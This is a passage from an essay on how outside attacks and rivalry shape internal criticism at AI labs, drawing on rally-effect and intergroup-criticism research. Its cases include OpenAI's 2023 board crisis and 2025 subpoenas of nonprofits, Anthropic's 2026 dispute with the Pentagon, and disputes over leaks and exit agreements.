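The two explanations have different implications for a lab. If staff rally out of attachment to the company, internal critics can only wait for the feeling to pass. If Brody is right, staff unite because the critics have gone quiet. A few senior researchers who kept objecting during an attack could then prevent a rally, because their colleagues would still hear reasons for doubt. But each of them would have to speak when doing so looks most disloyal, so each would do better to let someone else go first.

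### Siege mentality

A rally is usually brief, but a group can also settle into the belief that outsiders are against it. Daniel Bar-Tal and Dikla Antebi (1992), psychologists who studied Israeli society, called this siege mentality and defined it as a group's central belief that the rest of the world has highly negative intentions toward it. They built a general scale to measure it and another for Israel. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements like "most nations would conspire against us if they had the chance". Israelis who scored higher tended to be more ethnocentric and to take a harder line on the conflict with the Arab states.

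Bar-Tal and Antebi expected the belief to make members distrust outsiders, look for signs of bad intent, and feel entitled to defend themselves by almost any means. They also expected members to demand unity and put pressure on people who disagree, since disagreement looks like help for the enemy. But the survey evidence shows only that these attitudes are correlated, and people who already dislike outsiders may be more likely to believe that outsiders dislike them.

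An employee who thinks that one official wants to ruin the company may be right. Siege mentality is the broader belief that "the rest of the world" wants to ruin it, including regulators, journalists, rivals and protesters. Someone who believes that will probably treat an outside safety researcher with a good point as another attacker, and may see a colleague who repeats the point in the same way.

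### What changes when members can quit

Most of this research is about countries, and the biggest difference is that employees can leave more easily than citizens can. Citizens who dislike a war rarely emigrate, so polls still count them. Suppose 700 of a lab's 1,000 employees support its leaders. If 100 of the other 300 resign after an outside attack, support rises from 70 to 78 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. To an outsider, this looks just like a rally. It also fits Coser's account of how sects deal with dissent.

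As Hirschman saw, the possibility of exit also strengthens critics, though not all of them equally. The Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, which give them great leverage over their employers. A company can't easily demand conformity from someone a competitor would quickly hire. A recruiter or a junior analyst at the same lab has no such protection, so the pressure to unite is likely to fall mostly on people the company could easily do without.

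Citizens answer polls anonymously, but employees show support by signing letters, posting under their own names or applauding at meetings, where colleagues and managers can see who holds back. Employees often own shares too, so they can lose money when a chief executive falls, while citizens rarely do when a president falls. Companies also lack an opposition party. Democracies have politicians who are paid to disagree with the government and can hope to replace it, but at most companies nobody has that job, so the silence that Brody saw in a crisis is normal at many firms.

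Lab staff also belong to a profession that spans companies. They read the same papers, change employers often and have friends at rival labs. An attack on one company might therefore unite AI researchers across labs, and management doesn't control that kind of unity.

### OpenAI, November 2023

The most striking display of unity at a frontier lab came in November 2023. On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board fired Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the board's duty to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity came before any duty to investors. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who did not work there.

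By Monday, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered Altman a job. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The number soon passed 700, more than 90 percent of staff, which is about the same as the share of Americans who approved of Bush at his peak. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat.

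Plenty of staff clearly liked Altman, but the sentence many of them posted that weekend, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", is at least as much about one another as about him. They also had money at stake. A planned sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Microsoft had also promised jobs to everyone who left, as the staff noted in their letter, which made threatening to quit less risky.

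Peer pressure would have grown as more employees signed. When 500 had signed, about a third of the company had not, so each holdout was one of many. By the time 700 had signed, fewer than 70 remained, and if Altman returned, everyone would know or could guess who they were. The last 200 signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of the signers' opinions than the first 200. Toner said in a 2024 interview that employees had been led to believe the company would collapse unless Altman came back, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. She was not a neutral observer, having lost her board seat, but the small number of remaining holdouts makes her account plausible.

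Any of these motives could have led an employee to sign, so we can't tell from the letter how much each contributed. Later behavior helps a little. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team and had publicly called on the board to resign, quit in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to products. Evidently, an employee could want Altman back without trusting him on safety.

The episode also fits Brody's explanation better than the patriotic one. Staff could easily hear from Altman, the president Greg Brockman and most senior managers, but the directors gave them almost no reasons for removing Altman, and they had nowhere else to find the case against him. If the board had published detailed evidence on the Friday, far fewer employees might have signed the letter.

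This episode is a poor test of what outside hostility does, however, because the opponent was OpenAI's own board. Staff came to treat the people with legal authority over the company as outsiders attacking it. It is also unclear whether the fight was over safety. An outside law firm found, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of its review, that a breakdown of trust caused the firing and that concerns about product safety did not. But Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make the loss of trust hard to separate from concerns about safety. The staff's victory removed most of the directors who had been willing to overrule the chief executive, and an employee with a serious safety objection might one day have needed such directors.

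### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In Anthropic's case the attacker, the Pentagon, was outside the company. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first AI model on the department's classified networks. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the company insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

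Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the broader language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Amodei refused on February 26, with a statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien, 2026). Hegseth publicly ordered the designation the next day. Formal notice followed on March 4, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

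The conflict was also personal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, called him a "liar" with a "God-complex" on X, according to The Information. Few employees would have seen this as neutral scrutiny. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported insiders' estimates that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years, a threat large enough to affect every employee.

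Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply-chain risk. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation but agreed to speed up the case because Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). A California judge had already blocked a wider government ban. On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other AI companies for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It reaffirmed the designation on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

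The two courts then split over the designation. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" (quoted from CNN in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, 2026). On September 25 the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. In the majority's view, weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Newsday. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s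 Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the staff supported

Anthropic's employees at first appeared to rally behind the company. They cheered its moves in online posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On the day of Hegseth's order, Amodei sent them a 1,600-word memo that harshly attacked OpenAI and Altman and, as Fortune reported, told staff that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes". According to The Decoder, the memo also claimed that Anthropic had held its "red lines with integrity". The memo could illustrate Simmel's ideas about outside conflict, since it cast a rival as the villain and gave a flattering picture of the group.

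The memo reached the press within days, so at least one person with access to it wasn't uniting behind the company's leaders. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, describes Amodei's long habit of speaking openly to staff on Slack, the company's messaging system, and trusting them to keep what he says confidential.

We can't tell from the cheering what staff were loyal to, because Amodei had just done what many of them presumably wanted. On February 15, before the ultimatum, Axios reported "internal disquiet" among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon at all. The report relied on one unnamed source, but if it is accurate, the refusal brought management closer to its internal critics' position, and they could applaud without setting aside their doubts. Commercial motives don't make staff loyalties any clearer, because the designation endangered the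 company's contracts, but Claude also became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Android's stores, and Anthropic reported a record day for new users.

Support from people with no reason to be loyal to Amodei is better evidence that a principle was at work. Fortune reported that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and urging their own leaders to take the same position. The signers accused the other side of "trying to divide each company with fear". More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then filed a legal brief on Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They were backing a competitor against a customer their own employers wanted, which a norm shared across the profession can explain but the rally effect can't.

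At OpenAI, the same norm set staff against management. OpenAI agreed to a Pentagon contract just as Anthropic was losing its own. After a backlash from employees and the public, it added stronger language to the contract the following Monday, and Altman admitted that the hasty deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The next day, he told an all-staff meeting that employees might approve or disapprove of particular military operations, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript that Techdirt quotes from CNBC.

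Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed talks by March 5. A compromise that weakened the two limits could have shown whether Anthropic's staff were loyal to a principle or to their managers. Staff who cared about the limits would have resisted such a deal, while staff who had simply rallied to management would have accepted whatever terms Amodei brought back.

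Curi reports that researchers did complicate Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash. This would be the best evidence available that the principle also constrained management, but Curi gives it one sentence, with no source, no names and no account of what the researchers did. The sentence links to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which is about June's export controls and mentions neither a Pentagon contract nor any obstruction by researchers. The claim is plausible, given the earlier unease, but it is weak evidence.

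There is also little sign that Amodei tried to abandon Anthropic's limits and had to be stopped. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails a court released in the summer show Amodei holding to the same two limits throughout the negotiations. By Amodei's own account, the Pentagon offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about analyzing data acquired in bulk, and Anthropic refused. Amodei may have believed in the limits as firmly as anyone on the staff. If so, staff would have acted the same way out of loyalty to Amodei as out of loyalty to the principle, and the dispute didn't really test which loyalty was stronger.

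There is some evidence of a siege mentality at Anthropic, but less than one might expect. After the export directive in June, some employees were convinced that the administration was trying to harm the company's business, according to a New York Times report cited by Gizmodo. They had grounds for thinking so, and Judge Lin's finding of retaliation in the Pentagon case later gave them more. But the June order began with a warning from Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by sending engineers to Washington to work through the problem with government specialists, and the models were back on July 1. A company convinced that the whole world was against it would have found it hard to cooperate like this, and would have had to overlook the 149 former judges, the group of retired military officers and the Catholic theologians who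 filed briefs on its side.

If the dispute had produced a true rally, it should have protected Anthropic's management from criticism on other subjects too, but any such protection doesn't seem to have lasted long. In September, while the appeal was still undecided, several current employees publicly backed Jacob Coxon's parting warning. Curi calls this support for a departing critic "a remarkable show of internal solidarity". The summer's break-ins had given staff new reasons to speak by then, so a rally may have existed in March and worn off, as most do within months.

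The dispute may still have made some objections harder to raise. An engineer who argued in the spring that Claude was too unreliable to control weapons was helping the company's case, while one who argued that Anthropic couldn't control its own models was, whether they liked it or not, close to the Pentagon's claim that using Claude was a security risk. Of these two safety objections, the second was more useful to hear before the summer.

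## Why criticism from inside can be heard as disloyalty

An engineer who says a release is unsafe may be making the same point that a hostile official has just made about the company. Colleagues can judge the objection by its content, but they also know who raised it and who else is listening. Social psychologists have tested how much the speaker and the audience matter by changing one or the other while keeping the criticism the same.

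### The insider's advantage

People accept criticism of their group more readily from a member than from an outsider, a pattern called the intergroup sensitivity effect. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) gave Australians a script in which either an Australian or a foreigner made negative or positive comments about Australia. Readers tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well, but the same criticism from a foreigner made them defensive. University students reacted the same way to criticism of university students. A further experiment suggested that this was because readers saw insiders' criticism as more legitimate and more constructive.

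Knowing a group well doesn't seem to help an outsider who criticizes it. *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), from the University of Queensland, found that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. An outside safety researcher who has studied a lab's models for years may therefore get no more credit from its staff than a newcomer would. An employee should get a better hearing, but only while colleagues believe they mean well. Hornsey and others reported in 2004 that insiders who seemed only weakly attached to the group lost much of their advantage.

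Most of these studies asked people how they felt, which takes little effort to answer. *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, by Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, measured what people did. In five experiments, group members argued against an outsider's criticism before finishing their own work, even when they were paid for the work. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution*, by Thürmer and McCrea, combined those experiments (656 participants) with five more (787 participants) and found that people also gave up more money to punish an outside critic than an inside one. Giving participants another way to feel good about their group reduced the arguing. That resembles Turner and colleagues' finding that threatened groups solved problems better once they had an excuse for failure. When managers at an AI company spend time rebutting outsiders, they have less time for a memo from their own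 staff.

The intergroup sensitivity effect looks solid. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021), Thürmer and McCrea criticized the classic studies for having too few participants, but they found the effect again in a larger experiment. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that experiment as a success. Thürmer and McCrea also confirmed the effect in two later preregistered studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants.

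The explanation is less certain. In the 2021 experiment, the preference for inside critics was even larger among bystanders, who belonged to neither group and had nothing to defend. People may think that criticism of a group should come from its members. If so, a manager who doesn't feel threatened might still dismiss an outsider's point, so a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean that people at the company feel under attack.

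*Who says we are bad people* (2010) reported that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism when doing nothing might make others think badly of them. Their response depended on what the critic said and who was watching.

### When the group is in a conflict

*United we stand* (Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, 2010) came closest to testing what an attack does to internal critics. Half of the participants, who were Muslim Indonesians, first read an article about intense conflict between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia, and the other half read a neutral article. They all then read part of an interview in which the speaker criticized Muslims. Half believed the speaker was Muslim, and half believed the speaker was Christian.

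The Muslim critic had the usual advantage after readers saw the neutral article, but not after they saw the article about conflict, when they were more negative about both the critic and the comments. The conflict article did not change what readers thought of the critic's motives or how much they agreed with the message.

In the earlier model, this looks more like a rise in *q*, the chance of punishment, than a fall in *p*, the chance of changing the decision. Colleagues at a lab under attack might agree with a critic and still resent them for speaking. The critic might notice only the resentment and become too pessimistic about speaking again. However, this is one experiment on religious identity, and reading an article is a much weaker experience than having a firebomb thrown at your chief executive's house. Agreement is also only part of *p*, since managers can agree with an objection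 and do nothing.

### Who else is listening

People usually judge an internal critic more harshly for speaking in front of outsiders. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, 2005) describes three experiments that compared members who criticized their group to fellow members with members who did so to outsiders. Participants thought the critics who spoke to outsiders had chosen a less appropriate audience. In one experiment, participants also rated those critics' personalities less favorably and thought these critics had done the group more damage.

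In the third experiment, participants who were moderately attached to the group agreed less with a critic who spoke to outsiders and were less friendly toward that critic. Strongly attached participants agreed just as much and were friendlier. An employee who goes public might therefore lose the support of ordinary colleagues but keep that of the most devoted ones. This is contrary to the usual assumption that the most devoted members are the first to call a critic disloyal, but I wouldn't rely on it too heavily.

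In related experiments, people reported feeling more defensive toward an inside critic, but not an outside one, when they thought fellow members could see their reactions. In one of these experiments, only a relatively high-status audience weakened the insider's advantage. A company-wide messaging channel that executives read creates these conditions. Someone who would privately tell a critic "you have a point" may post a colder reply there, and everyone else will see only that reply.

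### Black sheep and loyal dissenters

An older line of research seems to predict the opposite of the insider's advantage. José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens (1988) found that Belgian students rated likeable Belgian students more favorably than likeable North African students, but rated unlikeable Belgian students more harshly than unlikeable North African ones. Marques and colleagues called this the black sheep effect. The usual explanation is that a bad member embarrasses the whole group, so the others protect its image by rejecting that person.

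If both findings are right, how colleagues treat an employee who objects depends on whether they see the objection as an attempt to improve the company or as misconduct that shames it. Outside attacks could make them more likely to see it as misconduct.

The black sheep effect may not be real, though. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that many of the supporting studies were tiny. One divided 37 people among four conditions. Their own six experiments, in France and the United States, had 1,132 participants. Some Americans read about a fight between American and foreign basketball fans and said how large a fine, up to $1,000, they would impose on whoever started it. French students judged someone who had expressed homophobic opinions or boasted of always being right. Across the six experiments, participants' judgments of insiders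 and outsiders differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.06, so any general effect in these settings would have to be very small.

These experiments don't show that labs treat dissenters fairly, because a brawling sports fan is not much like a researcher who objects to a skipped test. But they do mean that we can't assume colleagues will be especially cruel to one of their own.

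Dominic Packer argued in his normative conflict model (2008) that strongly attached members of a group are the most likely to speak up when they see a conflict between what the group does and what would be good for it, because they want the group to do better. People often assume instead that dissenters care less about the group than those who conform. In Packer's model, strongly attached members who see no conflict go along gladly, while weakly attached members who do see one tend to drift away, since fixing the group isn't worth the trouble to them. In experiments that Packer later ran with Alison Chasteen, strongly attached students were more willing to oppose a group norm when they thought about how it harmed the group, but not when they thought about how it harmed individuals.

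This fits Hirschman's view that loyal members have more reason to use voice. It also means that managers who treat dissent as disloyalty will often misjudge the people who care most. But Packer allowed that committed members may conform uneasily if they think dissent would itself hurt the group. An attack makes that more likely, because enemies can use whatever a critic says. So loyal employees may fall silent during an attack even if no one has threatened them.

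Packer's model, like most of the experiments, has had little testing where people's jobs are at stake. Many of the participants were students judging strangers they would never meet again. Participants in Thürmer and McCrea's studies spent money on punishment, which is closer to a real sanction, but they were punishing outsiders. None of these experiments involved a manager deciding whom to promote. They give reason to expect that a lab's staff will react to more than the content of an objection, but they don't show how much this affects anyone's career.

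### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether its outside critics were sincere or were working for an enemy. Musk was suing the company and had tried to buy it, and OpenAI had countersued, alleging harassment. It then used the litigation to subpoena nonprofits that had criticized it, at least seven according to an NBC News report cited by Futurism.

One was Encode, which had three full-time employees. It had campaigned for SB 53, a California bill to require more transparency from large AI companies and protect their whistleblowers, and had filed a brief in Musk's case supporting some of his arguments. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before telling the full story.

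thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz that is sharply critical of OpenAI, reproduces the nine requests and both sides' statements. Several requests concerned Musk, and one asked only about money that he or his businesses had given Encode. But others demanded the identity of every funder, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a news report from that October, described the requests as wide-ranging enough to bury some of the nonprofits in paperwork and legal fees.

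Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had quickly taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding. Kwon found this odd for a safety organization and said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called the subpoena a routine step and said the word "all" was standard language that lawyers on each side would negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

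Calvin had written, in the account Kwon was answering, that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He said a question about Musk alone might have been in good faith, but he thought OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received similar demands at his home in Oklahoma. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that Johnston would happily have said whether Musk funded the group, but the subpoena covered much more. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep its critics busy while officials in California and Delaware decided whether to approve its restructuring.

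Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, made the most damaging argument. Encode was not a party to the case, and its brief already included information about its funding. The Midas Project and two other subpoenaed groups that Page knew of had filed no brief in the case. All of these groups had criticized OpenAI's restructuring, and all had also publicly criticized Musk.

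Kwon included the Midas Project because it had run a campaign backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. This extended suspicion of an enemy to anyone who agreed with him. Many AI safety advocates opposed the restructuring for their own reasons, so their agreement with Musk was very weak evidence that they worked with him.

The subpoenas don't prove that OpenAI's leaders had a siege mentality. Johnston's commercial explanation, that the requests were about the restructuring, fits their breadth at least as well. The journalist Timothy Lee raised a more mundane possibility, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. That is harder to believe because Kwon later defended the requests instead of blaming the lawyers.

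Whatever the motive, the subpoenas could also have frightened OpenAI's own staff. Calvin said OpenAI had sought his private messages with its former employees, and Johnston said the requests amounted to asking for a list of every former employee his group had spoken to. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought current OpenAI employees had probably talked to Encode too. Any such employee would have had reason to worry about ending up in a court file. Calvin refused to hand over his private communications and said OpenAI never replied to his objection, but staff could not have known that in advance.

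### Joshua Achiam's objection

OpenAI faced one prominent objection from inside. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, quoted Calvin's account on X and wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Achiam said that speaking was "possibly a risk to my whole career", praised Calvin for coming forward, and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

He also took care to show that he was on the company's side. He wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us", said "we" throughout, and described his colleagues as compassionate people committed to the mission. This is roughly how an insider should talk if the experiments are right, and it fits the committed dissenter in Packer's model well. But he was speaking to an outside audience, about an outside critic, in the middle of a fight with Musk, all of which worked against any advantage he had as an insider.

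We know little about how colleagues received the post. Kwon kept defending the subpoenas. He had already said that the period for gathering evidence was over, so it was too late for Achiam to have them narrowed, though an apology was still possible. Achiam recalled OpenAI being more responsive in an earlier dispute over agreements that stopped departing staff from criticizing the company. He wrote that everyone had moved quickly to correct that mistake.

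In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist". On July 8 he announced that he would leave on July 24, after nine years. *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Announces Departure After Less Than Half a Year* (Qin, 2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that he gave no particular reason, but said he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and that people could now also work for the mission outside a frontier lab.

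I don't think the sequence of events justifies more than a suspicion that OpenAI punished him, though he had thought punishment possible. Roughly four months passed between the post and the end of the team, and a company can break up a seven-person team for many reasons. Several other senior safety staff left during the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), so his exit may have had nothing to do with the post. An impressive title without a team can be a promotion, a polite demotion or just a change of work. Employees deciding whether to copy him had no better information, though, and what happened to him could have discouraged them even if nobody had retaliated.

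Achiam testified at the Musk trial that Musk had once publicly called him a jackass during an argument about AI safety. Several colleagues thanked Achiam afterwards, including Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and colleagues gave him a golden statue of a jackass for standing up to Musk. Years later, when Musk was OpenAI's adversary and Achiam was questioning his own company's tactics, he thought doing so might end his career.

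### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic's staff

A group's beliefs about its competitors can also lead it to misjudge criticism. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit in late summer 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, November 26, 2026) describes how the company's good intentions could make it hard for staff to question its strategy.

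Many at Anthropic believe the company is more likely than its competitors to do good. If so, keeping it ahead is itself good, and anything that might make it fall behind needs a very strong justification. Zarkesh thinks this reasoning explains how Anthropic moved from doubting whether it should work on more capable models at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to pursuing AI that can improve itself.

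The belief also depends on competitors being untrustworthy. If OpenAI turned out to be about as careful as Anthropic, there would be much less reason to race it. Zarkesh therefore sees "an institutional incentive to maintain a pessimistic view" of competitors' intentions. Zarkesh says staff feel a similar incentive, because thinking better of other labs means wondering whether their own work has done harm.

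Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Labs guard these figures because they show how fast a competitor is improving. Sharing them could help labs agree on a pace of development, and Zarkesh called the decision "a true olive branch". Someone who already distrusts OpenAI can easily see it as a maneuver. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may well think a pacing system based on perplexity would favor it, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic could have good reasons to reject such a system, and even its own staff might struggle to tell those reasons from a wish to stay ahead.

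This problem is distinct from punishment, since nothing in Zarkesh's account requires a manager to threaten anyone. Zarkesh wrote of not having seen the full extent of "my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving. In Packer's model, committed members dissent only when they see that the group is doing harm, and they may not see it if staying ahead looks like a moral duty. A colleague who argued for meeting OpenAI halfway could then sound naive or disloyal, whatever the merits of the proposal.

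The letter is one person's account, written after a resignation, and Zarkesh also gives Anthropic considerable credit, including for giving outside evaluators access and for delaying its next large training run. A company that always put staying ahead first would be unlikely to have chosen that delay. Thinking a competitor is reckless may be convenient, but the distrust could also be accurate. Zarkesh describes pressure from competition rather than attack, and a lab that nobody had ever sued, blacklisted or firebombed could feel it just as strongly. The letter is therefore better evidence for the race between labs as an explanation than for external hostility, although open hostility between two labs would presumably make the distrust worse.

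### When a critic really is allied with a rival

A company under attack can reasonably suspect that some of its critics work for a competitor. Musk was suing OpenAI while running a rival business, and secretly paying a nonprofit to attack OpenAI would have served an unscrupulous rival's interests. If Encode had taken his money, a court and the public would have wanted to know.

But OpenAI would learn less from finding such a link than its managers might think. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a team skipped a safety test, and a critic with no ties to a rival says that it did. If such a critic would say so 60 percent of the time when it was true and 15 percent of the time when it was false, the manager should now put the chance at 50 percent. If the critic turns out to be a rival's paid agent who would have made the accusation whether or not it was true, the accusation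 is not evidence, and the manager should go back to 20 percent, not to zero. If the test has a log, reading it would be quicker than investigating the critic.

Who pays a critic matters most when a claim depends on the critic's word, as with an anonymous account of a private meeting, and hardly matters when the company can check the claim itself. OpenAI could check most of the nonprofits' objections to its restructuring, because they concerned who would control the company afterwards and OpenAI had the documents.

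When a critic's link with a rival does matter, a company can ask directly and narrowly whether the rival paid the critic and whether the two coordinated the campaign. OpenAI's request about Musk's donations was close to this, and even thezvi did not fault it. OpenAI could also have demanded that Musk, who was a party to the case, produce records of payments. It did not need to see what the nonprofits had said to legislators or former employees.

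The company should also keep the two inquiries apart. Someone who doesn't know who made the criticism can assess it first and write down what, if anything, the company should change. Lawyers can look into funding, and their findings shouldn't alter that assessment unless it relied on the critic's honesty. The same method would help with Zarkesh's problem. Anthropic could have staff evaluate a proposal for pacing AI development without telling them which lab suggested it, though they would probably guess the source of something as distinctive as OpenAI's perplexity figures.

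A critic's identity is even harder to hide when the critic is an employee, because only three people may have known enough to write a memo about an obscure test. If the company starts investigating an employee's outside contacts just after that employee objected to a release, the investigation will look like retaliation, even if the company has honest security reasons for it. Managers with such reasons can still answer the objection in writing first and leave the investigation to people who had no part in the release decision.

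## Leaks, secrecy and dismissals

A company under attack has an extra reason to fear leaks, because its enemies can use them. It may respond by limiting who can read internal safety discussions, and then by tightening the rules on talking to outsiders. Eventually it may fire an employee for breaching confidentiality by sharing a concern with an outside expert, even if nobody objects to the concern itself and colleagues used to share such concerns without trouble. But companies that face no hostility also restrict access to their secrets and punish leaks, so each step has an ordinary explanation too.

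### Facebook after the 2021 leaks

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election safety and misinformation, left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents. She could collect them because Facebook's internal social network let staff read the discussions of teams far from their own. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents that September, and Haugen testified to the US Senate on October 5. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff the same day that critics were taking the company's research out of context to give a false picture of the company. His statement is evidence, separate from how Facebook treated its staff, that its managers felt attacked.

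A week later, The New York Times reported that Facebook, citing leaks, was making some internal discussion groups private. The groups dealt with platform safety and elections, and the company planned to remove members whose jobs did not involve that work.

The change probably made objections less effective, even though it punished nobody. An engineer designing a new feature could no longer come across a safety team's finding that a similar feature had spread false stories. In terms of the earlier model, fewer people could hear an objection, so *p*, the chance that speaking up changes a decision, fell. Threat-rigidity theory predicts this narrowing of information.

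A sensible security manager might also have restricted only Facebook's safety discussions, suspicious as that looks, because Haugen's documents came largely from them. The leak had also caused much of the outside hostility, so we can't tell whether Facebook was reacting to that hostility or to the loss of its documents.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at risk was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, with Altman's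 signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI had released most former employees from the promise.

OpenAI's documents predate both the board's attempt to remove Altman and Musk's first lawsuit, so neither event can explain them. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included promises not to criticize the company, and said it would not enforce them. At both companies, the secrecy predated the outside criticism, which then reduced it.

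The reversal seems to have lasted. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 were publicly criticizing it about a week later. Under the old terms, that could have cost them their vested equity. But the reversal only freed former employees to criticize the company, and did not settle what current employees could tell outsiders about their work.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, a month before the Vox story. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

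In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, removed anything he thought sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

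Aschenbrenner also said that he had earlier sent board members a memo calling OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies badly inadequate, and that the company had formally warned him for it. He said OpenAI later told him that the memo was why it was firing him over the document instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

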